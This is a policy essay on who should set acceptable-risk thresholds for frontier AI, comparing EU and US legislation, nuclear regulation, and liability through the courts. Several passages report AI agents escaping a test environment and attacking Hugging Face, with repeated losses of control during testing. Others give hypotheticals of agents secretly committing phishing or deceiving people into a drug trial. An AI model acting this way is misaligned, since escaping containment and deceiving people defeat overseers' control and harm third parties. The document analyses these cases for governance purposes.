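In Europe, the AI Act requires the Commission to amend the 10^25 threshold when necessary to keep up with the state of the art, for example because algorithms have become more efficient. The Commission does this through a delegated act, a regulation it writes under a power granted by the EU's legislature. The new threshold takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents national governments, objects within three months. They can extend this period by another three months, and either can revoke the Commission's power. A scientific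 panel of independent experts advises the Commission's AI Office and can formally alert it to a model that seems to pose systemic risk, even one below the threshold.

As with the old export limits on supercomputers, a change to the threshold takes effect unless politicians block it. The Commission's consolidated text of the Act still has 10^25, the figure the legislature chose in 2024, although Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above it by mid-2025. The Commission may feel little pressure to change the figure because it can apply the extra duties to individual models below the threshold and exempt individual models above it. Still, judging by the European experience so far, a body that can revise a threshold quickly may leave it unchanged.

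### What the FRONTIER Act hands over

The most detailed American design is the *FRONTIER Act*, which Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced in the U.S. House in July 2026. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a single official with rulemaking power. Within 180 days of enactment, the Under Secretary would have to issue minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks, criteria for when a change to a model or framework is big enough to trigger new duties, and rules for licensing independent verification organizations (IVOs). IVOs are private bodies that judge whether a developer's safety practices are adequate.

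The bill sorts developers into three tiers, all of which start from a model trained with more than 10^26 operations:

| Tier | Revenue over 36 months | AI spending over 36 months | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Report on each new model; report serious incidents |
| Large | Above $50 million | At least $1 billion | Also publish and follow a framework; yearly compliance audit |
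| Very large | Above $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Also hire an IVO to judge whether safety practices are adequate |

The Under Secretary must review these coverage thresholds at least every two years but may only raise them. The bill also requires the Under Secretary to cover the models that present catastrophic risk and to account for advances in algorithmic efficiency. The raise-only rule is hard to reconcile with these requirements, because advances in efficiency are a reason to lower the thresholds.

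King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation who strongly supports the bill, wants Congress to allow the number to be raised or lowered. He would also let a model qualify through high scores on designated benchmarks. He points out that a company can spend well over $10 billion before it earns any revenue and still fall outside the top tier, because the bill requires both revenue and spending.

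### Who decides how safe is safe enough

Congress does say something about acceptable risk in this bill. It defines "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" as enough mitigation to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and magnitude of both. If B is the expected benefit, p the probability of a catastrophe and H the harm it would do, a simple version of the test is:

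B > p × H, or p < B ÷ H

Suppose a model will bring $20 billion of benefits over its lifetime. American transport officials value a prevented death at roughly $13 million, so a disaster that killed 1,000 people would do $13 billion of harm. Benefits divided by harm (B ÷ H) is then more than one, and the model passes even if the disaster is certain. A pandemic that killed 10 million people would do $130 trillion of harm, and the model would pass if the probability of the pandemic were below about 1 in 6,500.

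The definition allows the first of those results, though no responsible verifier would accept it. It also doesn't specify whether to count all of a model's benefits or only what it adds to existing models. If the extra benefit were $1 billion, the limit for the pandemic would tighten to 1 in 130,000. The bill doesn't set a value for a life or specify how cautious to be when estimates of p differ by a factor of a thousand. It settles the form of the first of the three trade-offs that Koessler and colleagues list and leaves the other two open.

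Several parties answer these questions in turn. The developer names risk thresholds in its own framework, as it does under the state laws. An organization that wants an IVO licence then submits a plan with its proposed benchmarks, metrics and methods. Expert panels may advise the Under Secretary, who can license the organization only after finding every element of the plan adequate. Once licensed, the IVO judges whether a particular developer has reached the acceptable level, and it reports at least every six months.

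In effect, the IVO sets the acceptability threshold, within any limits the Under Secretary imposes through the licence. Two IVOs with different methods could set different thresholds, which would lose much of the advantage of a single rule. The Under Secretary could prevent this by issuing detailed minimum requirements for assessments. But the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* calls the rulemaking authority "narrow", so the sponsors may not want such detailed requirements.

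A developer can also fail the assessment without breaking the law. After a critical report, it has 14 days to tell the IVO what it intends to do, and the IVO has another 7 days to say whether that is enough. The Under Secretary receives both responses, and the developer publishes a redacted version of the report. The bill's penalties of up to $1 million a day apply to a developer that doesn't hire an IVO, denies it access or fails to report, but not to one that reports honestly that it will ignore the advice. The Under Secretary might close this gap, because the bill calls for rules on circumstances "mandating corrective action". Otherwise, the main backstop is the Secretary of Commerce's power to issue an emergency order, which can be used only when there is an imminent catastrophic risk.

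The IVO system comes from an idea called regulatory markets, which Hadfield and Jack Clark of Anthropic proposed for AI in 2023. The government sets the goal, licensed private regulators compete to find the best way of reaching it, and the government takes away the licence of any that fail. Private bodies can pay for scarce specialists and change their methods as the technology changes. King likes the FRONTIER Act for this reason, and because Congress wouldn't have to write technical standards that would soon go out of date. But the government must be able to tell when a private regulator has missed the goal, and "benefits outweigh risks" is too vague for that, at least until something goes wrong.

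### Amodei's agency

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) set out five principles for AI legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He runs Anthropic, which would have to obey such legislation. He proposes that a government agency set the thresholds. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes "a qualified agency" that would stop companies from training or releasing models whose capabilities had outpaced their safeguards, even if no danger was imminent. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile opinion column, says Amodei names the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests advanced models. CAISI has no regulatory authority now, as King notes, so Congress would have to give it some.

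This goes further than Anthropic's framework of June 2026. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the framework covered developers that met a compute threshold of 10^25 operations and a minimum for revenue or research spending, and it called for a review of these criteria at least once a year. It also proposed moving to capability thresholds eventually. By November, Amodei preferred capability thresholds as a way to slow the whole field. Parekh reports that Amodei chose them over a cap on research compute because they reward companies for making models safer.

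Amodei also wants a waiting period before a significantly more capable model can help build its successors. The statute would set it at perhaps 60 to 90 days, and the agency could lengthen it substantially. (The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day waiting period.) His proposal would let experts make the legislature's starting point stricter, whereas the FRONTIER Act lets them only loosen coverage. If Congress is worried mainly about falling behind the technology, Amodei's approach makes more sense.

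The outline doesn't specify how much protection a given capability requires. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports much of it but asks who would audit the risk assessments and who would decide whether they were good enough. An agency with power to block a model would have to make that decision for every model it examined.

### How nuclear regulators chose a number

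The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has faced a similar problem, because the Atomic Energy Act requires "adequate protection" of the public but doesn't say how much protection is adequate. After the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979, the NRC agreed to state its safety policy explicitly. It held public workshops in 1981, published a draft in 1982, and began a trial of a revised version in 1983. It issued the final policy in August 1986, more than seven years after the accident.

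The policy has two numerical goals. For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of a prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of dying in all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of a fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other causes of cancer. At the time, about 5 Americans in 10,000 died in accidents each year and about 2 in 1,000 died of cancer, so the limits came to:

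0.001 × (5 × 10^-4) = 5 × 10^-7 a year for prompt deaths

0.001 × (2 × 10^-3) = 2 × 10^-6 a year for cancer deaths

The commissioners chose 0.1% because they judged that an added risk this small would not be significant to the people who bore it. Engineers could not have derived the figure from physics. Unlike the test in the FRONTIER Act, the commissioners' limit doesn't loosen when the plant's electricity becomes more valuable.

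Nobody can observe a risk of one in two million directly, so the NRC's staff came to rely on intermediate measures that they could calculate from the failure rates of pumps, valves and operators. The best known limits the frequency of core damage to 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, and another limits the frequency of a large early release of radiation to 1 in 100,000. Koessler and colleagues recommend a similar procedure for AI, and cite American nuclear regulators as a rare example of using risk thresholds in this indirect way.

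The NRC uses the goals to help decide whether to demand expensive improvements at existing plants, but a plant that misses one hasn't broken a rule. Since 1998 it has also used the related measures to judge owners' requests to change their licences. It will generally consider a change that raises the core damage frequency by less than one in a million a year, and becomes more demanding as the increase grows.

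The 1986 policy also suggested a limit of one in a million per year for a "large release" of radioactive material, but the NRC ended the effort in 1993 because its staff couldn't find a workable definition of a large release. Those staff were nuclear engineers with decades of operating data on broadly similar reactors. An AI commission would have much less data, about models that change every few months, so a comparable number for AI may take longer than seven years. The FRONTIER Act's 180 days are realistic for writing rules about paperwork and licensing, but probably not for setting a defensible limit on risk.

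### Capture

A regulator may come to serve the industry it regulates, which economists call capture. AI regulation seems especially vulnerable because most of the specialists a commission needs have worked for AI companies, hope to, or depend on them for access. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted accusations that Anthropic wanted strict rules to lock in its dominance. Hot Air has since made a similar accusation, claiming that the outside evaluators belong to a movement Anthropic helped fund. Westover and Sheffield worry instead that companies would "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval".

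Anthropic's lobbying has given critics a more concrete objection. Ramzanali and Lenhart describe a leaked draft bill that the company had shared privately with lawmakers. They say it would have let companies pay their own evaluators and made it very hard for the government to block a model. Anthropic has promised to rewrite parts of it. Charlie Bullock of LawAI agrees with many of the proposals in Amodei's essay but says the company should be judged on its actions.

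Defenders of commissions can reply that companies already set their own acceptability thresholds, so even a regulator that listens to them too much would add some outside control. Legislators are also open to lobbying, and they don't have to publish a record of comments and reasons. This reply is fair, but it doesn't fully answer Westover and Sheffield, because official approval could lead customers and politicians to relax when they shouldn't.

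Amodei's June framework used the Federal Aviation Administration as a model, but the FAA's history shows that industry capture can prevent even a strict standard written by experts from being applied properly. When the agency certified the Boeing 737 MAX, its rule was that a catastrophic failure should have a probability below one in a billion per flight-hour. But the FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees, and Boeing's safety analysis put a malfunction of the plane's new flight-control software in a less serious category, which had a looser limit. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people.

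A commission's structure can reduce the risk that it favors the industry it regulates. In 1974 Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and gave the regulation to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The FRONTIER Act instead combines the two roles by putting AI safety in the Commerce Department, whose main purpose is to help American business. SB 1047's board was better protected because several authorities were to appoint its members.

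### Shopping for a lenient verifier

Under the FRONTIER Act, each very large developer would choose its own IVO. King expects competition to improve quality, because no developer wants a verifier known for being slow, incompetent or expensive. But a lenient verifier could meet all three preferences. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities. The official inquiry into the crisis found that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's rated triple-A in 2006 were later downgraded.

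The best evidence on how to make auditors less dependent on the companies they check comes from a two-year experiment in Gujarat, India, which Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan published in 2013. Factories there hired their own pollution auditors, who tended to report emissions just under the legal limit when the true figures were above it. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories cut their pollution.

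Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary can order an extra assessment to reproduce the findings of an independent verification organisation (IVO). The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's licence if models it approved turn out not to meet the standard, unless it had flagged the problem and the developer failed to fix it. The bill leaves conflict-of-interest rules to the Under Secretary, but it doesn't provide for random assignment of IVOs to developers or for a central fund. It also protects IVOs from lawsuits over a catastrophe except in cases of wilful misconduct, so a careless IVO would risk little beyond its licence. Assigning IVOs to developers would take only a small amendment and would remove most of the incentive to shop around, but it would also weaken the competition that supporters of regulatory markets are counting on.

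Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a self-regulatory body for AI like FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers. Ramzanali and Lenhart raise a related doubt about this idea, arguing that FINRA works because a government agency supervises it and it enforces laws that Congress passed. ARI would go further and have the government do the verifying at first, since no independent private market for it exists yet.

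### Staff and accountability

A commission needs funding to hire experts. The FRONTIER Act creates its Under Secretary in the definitions section and provides no general budget for the office, only fees to cover the cost of registering developers. An earlier draft from the same sponsors would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI, and King thinks Congress should still fund it heavily. The NRC shows that fees can fund an expert regulator. It has a staff of well over two thousand, and Congress requires it to recover nearly all of its budget from the companies it regulates. A few AI developers with revenues in the billions could pay for a good regulator without much difficulty, but because the commission would depend on so few companies, Congress should set the fees so that nobody can bargain over them.

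Accountability is harder to arrange. The Under Secretary would answer to the Secretary of Commerce, who makes the appointment, and the bill doesn't mention Senate confirmation. At the NRC, the president nominates five commissioners for staggered terms, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to the same party. These rules make the commissioners harder for any one politician to control, but voters can't easily remove them. In the EU, Parliament or the Council can block a new threshold, which preserves a political check. American constitutional law limits how far Congress can copy that arrangement and how loosely it can delegate.

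Congress could instead make the value judgment itself and leave the commission to translate it into tests. It might borrow the NRC's ratio and say that all frontier models together must not add more than 0.1% to the number of Americans who die in accidents. About 200,000 Americans die in accidents each year, so the limit would be 200 expected deaths a year, which is equivalent to a 1 in 50,000 chance each year of a disaster that kills 10 million people. Voters could understand that number and argue about it, and members of Congress would have to defend it. But the commission would still have to determine which capabilities, with which safeguards, keep the risk below 1 in 50,000, and AI risk estimates are still far too unreliable for anyone to do that with confidence.

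## The case for courts

A court can set a safety standard without first estimating the chance of a disaster, because it usually starts with a harm that has already happened. An injured person sues, and the court sets a standard in the course of deciding whether the defendant was careful enough.

In a negligence case, the plaintiff must show that the defendant owed her a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable person would have, and injured her as a result. Lawyers call the required level of precaution the standard of care. Suppose a jury finds a developer negligent because nobody was monitoring its overnight tests of a model with hacking skills. The verdict binds only the two parties, and juries don't give reasons. But other developers' insurers and future plaintiffs' lawyers will start asking who monitors tests at night. If an appeals court upholds the verdict in a written opinion,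 lower courts in that state have to follow its reasoning. After a few such cases, companies will treat overnight monitoring as compulsory, although no legislature or agency has required it.

Voluntary standards can become binding in a similar way. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that they already carry legal force, because American courts judge negligence by reasonable practice, not merely common practice. A plaintiff's lawyer could show a jury NIST's guidance on AI risk, or the safety framework the developer published to comply with state law.

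### Radios, mine props and benzene

In March 1928 two tugs, the *T.J. Hooper* and the *Montrose*, lost two coal barges in a gale off New Jersey. Other tugs had heard storm warnings on the radio and taken shelter. These two had no working radio, and few tug companies supplied one. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand held the owners liable anyway. A whole industry may be too slow to adopt a new device, he wrote, and "Courts must in the end say what is required". (The decision was less of a leap than its reputation suggests. The trial judge had found that radios, often the crew's own, were already close to universal on coastal tugs.)

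By Hand's reasoning, an AI developer can't defend a weak safeguard by showing that its rivals' safeguards are just as weak. That matters in an industry where a few companies set common practice.

*Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949) concerned a miner who died when the side of an underground roadway fell on him. British law required mine owners to make these roads secure unless doing so was not "reasonably practicable". Lord Justice Asquith explained that an owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may leave out a precaution only if these would be grossly disproportionate to the risk. The Coal Board lost because it had not shown such a disproportion.

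British regulators have built much of their safety system on that test. A nuclear operator whose risk lies between the two limits, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million a year, must keep reducing it until further precautions would be grossly disproportionate. Asquith gave no figure for "grossly". Regulators later suggested that a precaution could be worth taking even if it cost twice the value of the harm it prevents when the risk to the public is low, and up to ten times that value when the risk is high.

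In the Benzene case of 1980, the US Supreme Court struck down a new limit on benzene in workplace air. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had lowered the limit from 10 parts per million to 1 without first showing that workers faced a significant risk at 10. Justice John Paul Stevens gave two examples of what he meant by significant. A one in a billion chance of fatal cancer from a drink of chlorinated water clearly wouldn't count, but a reasonable person might well think the risk was significant if regularly breathing petrol vapours carried a one in a thousand chance of death.

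Stevens said that he was not imposing a "mathematical straitjacket", and no majority of the Court joined his opinion. OSHA adopted his figure anyway, and has since treated a one in a thousand risk of death over a 45-year working life, or about 1 in 45,000 a year, as clearly significant. No scientist had derived the number, and neither side had asked for it. It lasted because OSHA needed a number that courts would uphold. State legislatures similarly took the 10^26 threshold from an executive order that had used it as a placeholder. OSHA reissued the limit of 1 part per million in 1987, with the risk estimates the Court had wanted.

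### What courts have going for them

Congress can leave a bill undecided because its members are busy or divided, but a court can't do that with a case. On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, each in their own state's courts. Taylor, Friedman and Matelis (2026), in *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*, observe that the eight "did not wait for federal artificial intelligence rules". The attorneys general relied on existing state consumer laws.

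Courts also decide cases on facts that a legislature would have had to predict. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* counts roughly 1,200 agents in the incident, 700 of which took part in the attack. A court can ask what OpenAI knew beforehand, which alarms it missed and what better containment would have cost. The plaintiff can demand internal documents and question employees under oath, which helps with the problem, raised by Hadfield, that only company insiders know some basic facts about frontier models.

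Courts can correct a bad rule quickly if the right case comes along. In 1927 the Supreme Court ruled against the widow of a driver killed at a railway crossing. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that a driver who can't be sure whether a train is coming must stop and, if necessary, get out and look. In 1934 the Court heard another driver's case and dropped the rule. Getting out could be useless or even dangerous, since a train might arrive while the driver walked back to his truck. Congress took far longer than seven years to amend the Delaney Clause.

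The argument that courts are hard to lobby comes mainly from Gabriel Weil, a law professor and a leading advocate of AI liability. His newest article, *AI Governance Under Political Constraints*, summarised by LawAI, argues that courts are structurally harder to capture than agencies that write rules. Licensing rules tend to reflect the industry's influence and protect large companies from new competitors. A jury is harder to influence because it disbands after hearing one case.

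Companies have some influence over what courts decide, however. A developer that expects many lawsuits can settle the cases it might lose and fight the ones it will probably win, so that the published rulings tend to favor it. Most American states also elect at least some of their judges, and companies can donate to their campaigns. If a court still makes a rule that companies oppose, they can lobby the legislature to overturn it.

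### The arithmetic of care

Fifteen years after *The T.J. Hooper*, Hand expressed the standard of care as algebra. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a barge had broken loose in New York Harbor while the man in charge of it was ashore. Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability of an accident (P), the loss if one happened (L) and the burden of preventing it (B). Leaving out a precaution is negligent if B is less than P × L. Most precautions reduce a risk without removing it, so the useful version is:

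B < (probability before − probability after) × L

Take a model that might cause a $1 billion loss, and a safeguard that would cut the probability from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000:

(0.001 − 0.0001) × $1,000,000,000 = $900,000

A developer that skips the safeguard is negligent if it would have cost $500,000, but not if it would have cost $2 million.

Now suppose the safeguard still reduces the risk tenfold, but nobody knows how large the risk was to begin with.

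| Probability without the safeguard | Probability with it | Most the law requires the developer to spend |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | $90,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | $900,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | $9 million |

If the safeguard costs $1 million, the law requires it in the bottom row but not in the other two. The top and bottom rows differ by a factor of a hundred, and experts on AI risk could easily disagree by that much. A jury could therefore reasonably decide either way, and the developer can't know the outcome beforehand. The FRONTIER Act's test for acceptable risk has the same weakness.

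The formula still works for cheap precautions. An alarm that costs $20,000 and reduces the risk tenfold is worth buying in every row. In *The T.J. Hooper*, a radio cost little and storms were common, so Hand didn't need to know the exact odds of losing a barge. A court could just as confidently require a developer to monitor its tests, but would struggle to decide whether the developer should have delayed a valuable model by six months.

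Courts seldom ask juries to do this calculation, and *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) notes that scholars disagree about whether it captures what negligence means. The paper also warns that developers' lawyers will conveniently argue that their clients can predict a model's benefits accurately but can't possibly predict its harms.

### Paying for harm without proof of fault

Under strict liability, a developer pays for the harm its model causes even if it took every reasonable precaution, so courts don't have to decide how careful it should have been. Courts already apply this rule to activities that are uncommon and dangerous even when done carefully. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil gives the examples of a neighbour who uses dynamite or keeps a tiger, and he would treat frontier AI development in much the same way.

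Under this rule, the developer does Hand's calculation using its own information and bears the loss if it gets the answer wrong. The court decides only whether the model caused the harm and how much damage it did. Nobody sets a threshold for acceptable risk, because the developer chooses how much risk to run and pays for the harm that results.

Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, prefers this to negligence because courts tend to ask narrow questions in negligence cases. If an SUV driver hits a pedestrian, a court will ask whether he was drunk or texting, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether he should have bought a lighter car. Similarly, Weil expects courts to ask whether an AI developer used established safety techniques, but not whether it should have built the model at all given how little anyone knows about controlling it. If he is right, courts deciding negligence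 cases will mostly not examine the decision that an acceptability threshold is meant to govern.

Several bills would put the idea into practice. Weil helped design Rhode Island's Senate Bill 358, which applies when an AI system does something that would be a legal wrong if a human did it. In his example, a user asks an agent to start a profitable internet business, and the agent secretly turns to phishing and identity theft. The developer would have to pay if neither the user nor any company that modified the model intended this or could reasonably have foreseen it. Assemblyman Andrew Macurdy's New Jersey bill, A5090, would let the state attorney general seek penalties and damages whenever a developer's system engages in criminal conduct, according to an op-ed he wrote with Weil that LawAI reproduced.

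The Future of Life Institute's model bill, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), covers only catastrophes. It makes a developer strictly liable when a model trained with more than 10^26 operations causes at least 100 deaths, at least 500 serious injuries, at least $1 billion of property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. These totals can come from one event or accumulate over 12 months. A company that publishes a model's weights stays liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years, even if someone else has modified the model. Like the state laws, the bill would not cover a dangerous model trained efficiently enough to stay below the compute threshold.

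All of these proposals rely on a legislature to write the rule and a court to apply it. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, says explicitly that he is not arguing for judge-made law. He thinks judges might take too long to establish strict liability, and companies need to know the rule before they build. Judges might also weaken it. American courts adopted strict liability for defective products in the mid-twentieth century, but *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes how the doctrine has moved back towards negligence. A plaintiff who claims a design defect now generally has to show that a reasonable alternative design existed, which for a frontier model would mean a technical argument about how else to build it.

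### Harms too large to pay for

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell named four factors for choosing between lawsuits and rules set in advance: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether the injurer would be sued, and what each system costs to run.

The case for liability is stronger when companies understand their own activities better than the government does. AI developers know more about their models, but the government has classified information about weapons and can compare several companies' test results. Neither can reliably estimate the probability of a catastrophe. The developers' greater knowledge is therefore only a slight reason to prefer liability for catastrophic harm.

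Companies' limited ability to pay is a strong argument against relying on courts. In the earlier example, a pandemic kills 10 million people, a loss of $130 trillion. Cutting its probability from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 is worth $117 billion to society. A company worth $1 trillion can't lose more than it has, so the same reduction is worth at most $900 million to its shareholders. The threat of a lawsuit therefore gives the company less than 1% of the incentive it should have.

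The chance that a developer will escape a lawsuit also favours regulation. Hugging Face noticed the attack on its systems and told OpenAI about it. It would be much harder to trace an epidemic to advice that a chatbot gave a terrorist two years earlier. Even if someone did, the developer could argue that the terrorist's crime broke the chain of causation, or that he had tricked the model into ignoring its safeguards. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* would allow that last defence only where the trick was sophisticated. Weil accepts that some harms have no plausible defendant. If Meta publishes a model, Chinese companies learn from it, and the competition pushes OpenAI into releasing something dangerous, nobody can sensibly sue Meta.

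In most industries, liability is cheaper to run than regulation, because courts spend money only when something goes wrong, while a regulator has to inspect everyone. But there are so few frontier AI developers that regulating them would cost little compared with the harm at stake. Shavell concluded that society should generally use both liability and regulation, and for catastrophic AI harm his factors favour relying mainly on regulation.

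Weil's answer to the payment problem is to make developers pay for near misses. He imagines an AI system that deceives 100 people into joining a dangerous drug trial, each of whom suffers $100,000 of harm. Ordinary compensation comes to $10 million. Suppose the jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion:

0.002 × $1,000,000,000,000 = $2 billion

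Weil would add this amount as punitive damages, which come to $20 million per victim. The developer would then pay for the catastrophe it risked while it still has the money.

Weil notes legal obstacles. Courts normally require malice or recklessness before awarding punitive damages, and they dislike awards that are many times the compensation. In 2003 the Supreme Court said that few awards above a single-digit multiple would be constitutional. Weil's example uses a multiple of 200, which comes to $2 billion. At nine times compensation, the developer would pay $90 million, less than 5% of that amount.

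The 0.2% is also a guess. If the true figure could be ten times higher or lower, the right award is somewhere between $200 million and $20 billion. Weil replies that regulators have to make the same estimate, and that a jury makes it later, after seeing how the system failed. Seeing the failure is a real advantage, but a jury learns much more from a fraudulent drug trial about the chance of another than about the chance of a trillion-dollar disaster. The size of the award also depends on how often a risky deployment leads to a lawsuit. If only one in ten does, the award has to be ten times larger to deter developers equally well. Weil concedes that his scheme works badly if smaller accidents are unlikely to happen before a catastrophe.

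Weil would therefore also require insurance, with larger policies for more capable models. A developer that couldn't buy a policy, or raise enough money from investors to cover itself, couldn't deploy its model. This would help answer the objection that courts act only after the harm, but it would give insurers much of the power to decide how much risk is acceptable, and they may not want that power. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports that insurers are adding more exclusions as losses from AI mount. It favors strict but capped liability for catastrophic accidents, because a cap makes a risk easier to insure. American nuclear law has capped liability in this way since 1957. Weil rejects the nuclear model because the public bears any loss above the cap, and those losses worry him most.

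### Fifty states and one safe harbour

Courts in different states can set different standards of care. Since 1938 the Supreme Court has left ordinary injury law to the states, so if California's courts require a safeguard and Texas's don't, no higher court will normally resolve the difference. Kevin Frazier, a law fellow at the University of Texas, raises this objection and also doubts that judges have the technical expertise. Weil replies that the basic principles of negligence are much the same in every state, and that strict liability requires no particular precautions that could differ between states. His reply works well for strict liability but is weaker for negligence, because courts can agree that a developer must take reasonable care and still disagree about whether a particular test was reasonable.

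Dean Ball, who with Ramakrishnan proposed regulating companies instead of models, has a different objection to AI lawsuits. He argues in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, that plaintiffs sue whoever has the most money, usually the developer, even if another company or the user is more to blame. He proposes a liability shield, which *Liability for Misuse of Models* describes in detail. If a developer volunteered to meet the safety standards of a government-licensed private body, nobody could sue the developer over harm its customers caused by misusing its models. A developer that was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent would lose this protection.

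A private body would write the standard of care for customer misuse, and a court would step in only after serious misconduct. The shield wouldn't cover a model that escaped its developer's control, so it wouldn't have protected OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack. Ball suggests that the shield might also stop applying above a certain amount of damage, such as $500 million. *Liability for Misuse of Models* proposes a much lower limit, around $50 million to $70 million, so that developers keep some of the risk and their insurers have a reason to check the tests. The lower limit seems better, because a $500 million limit would leave victims of some very serious accidents with nobody to sue except a customer who probably couldn't pay.

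The Foundation for American Innovation's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* (2025) lists COVID vaccines, SpaceX launches and mobile phone towers among the technologies that have had liability shields. But vaccines and rockets need government approval first, and in most of the United States frontier models don't.

### The suits so far

The lawsuit most closely related to safety thresholds is California's case against OpenAI, which Attorney General Rob Bonta filed in San Francisco on 16 November 2026. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous but tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also says that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. In the Associated Press report *California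 Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI's spokesman said that the suit singles the company out for a problem every major lab has found, and that OpenAI has since strengthened its safeguards.

Bonta is suing under California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance, an old doctrine about conduct that harms a whole community, rather than for negligence. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value. The court may therefore have to weigh much the same things as Hand did.

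The other suits mostly concern harm to users and people near them. The eight states allege that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that endangered children and other vulnerable people. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports large identical passages in the eight complaints, which share the same lawyers. Because the states filed separately, eight courts could still rule differently on nearly the same argument.

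Several cases have stalled over whether the ordinary rules apply to a chatbot. Families and survivors of a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University have sued OpenAI in federal court. *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (Field, 2026) reports that the company argued in October that ChatGPT isn't a product, and so can't be a defective one. The plaintiffs amended their claims, and on 25 November OpenAI was again asking the court to dismiss them, according to *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026).

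The lawsuits against OpenAI over a mass shooting in Canada concern a duty that judges created. California's Supreme Court ruled in 1976 that a psychotherapist whose patient seriously threatens someone must take reasonable steps to protect that person. Field (2026) reports in *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits* that OpenAI rejects being held to the same standard. If the court disagrees, developers will have to decide which conversations to report to the police, and courts in later cases will have to decide how good their detection must be.

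The nearest thing to a verdict on software design came in March 2026, when a California jury awarded $6 million to a young woman harmed by Instagram and YouTube. Harrison Dupré (2026) explains in *Meta’s Big Court Defeat Has Huge Implications for Lawsuits* that her case targeted features the companies had built, such as infinite scroll, rather than other users' posts. Lawyers are making the same argument about chatbots, though both companies said they would appeal the verdict. The Nation's *A Landmark Suit Against Meta and YouTube Opens the Floodgate* reports that Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, and its partner Google ended two suits over teenagers' suicides without admitting liability. The terms are secret, so other developers learned nothing about what the companies should have done differently.

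None of these suits has yet fixed a technical standard for an AI developer, but California's might. Bonk (2026), in *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*, reports that the state wants OpenAI to adopt monitoring systems and secure testing environments. The judge would then have to decide what counts as secure. Such an order would matter far more than the fines. The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of the two named defendants, so they would owe $400,000 in total if the court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations by each. The court could count differently, for instance by treating each misleading statement as a violation. An order would bind only OpenAI, although its rivals would no doubt read it closely.

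## How well judges assess technical evidence

If California's case against OpenAI goes to trial, a judge will have to decide what makes a testing environment secure after hearing experts who disagree. There will probably be no jury, because the California Supreme Court held in 2020 that there is no right to a jury in suits under the Unfair Competition Law. Most judges have spent their careers in law, and researchers have been testing for about 25 years how well they handle technical evidence.

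### What the law asks of a judge

For much of the twentieth century, many American courts admitted scientific evidence if scientists in the field generally accepted the method behind it. The Supreme Court replaced that test for federal courts in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993). The ruling made trial judges "gatekeepers", who must decide for themselves whether an expert's method is reliable enough for a jury to hear about it. *Making Science Clear in Court*, from the Association for Psychological Science, lists four factors the Court suggested they consider: whether any observation could prove the theory wrong, whether other scientists reviewed the work before publication, how often the method gives a wrong answer, and whether the field accepts it.

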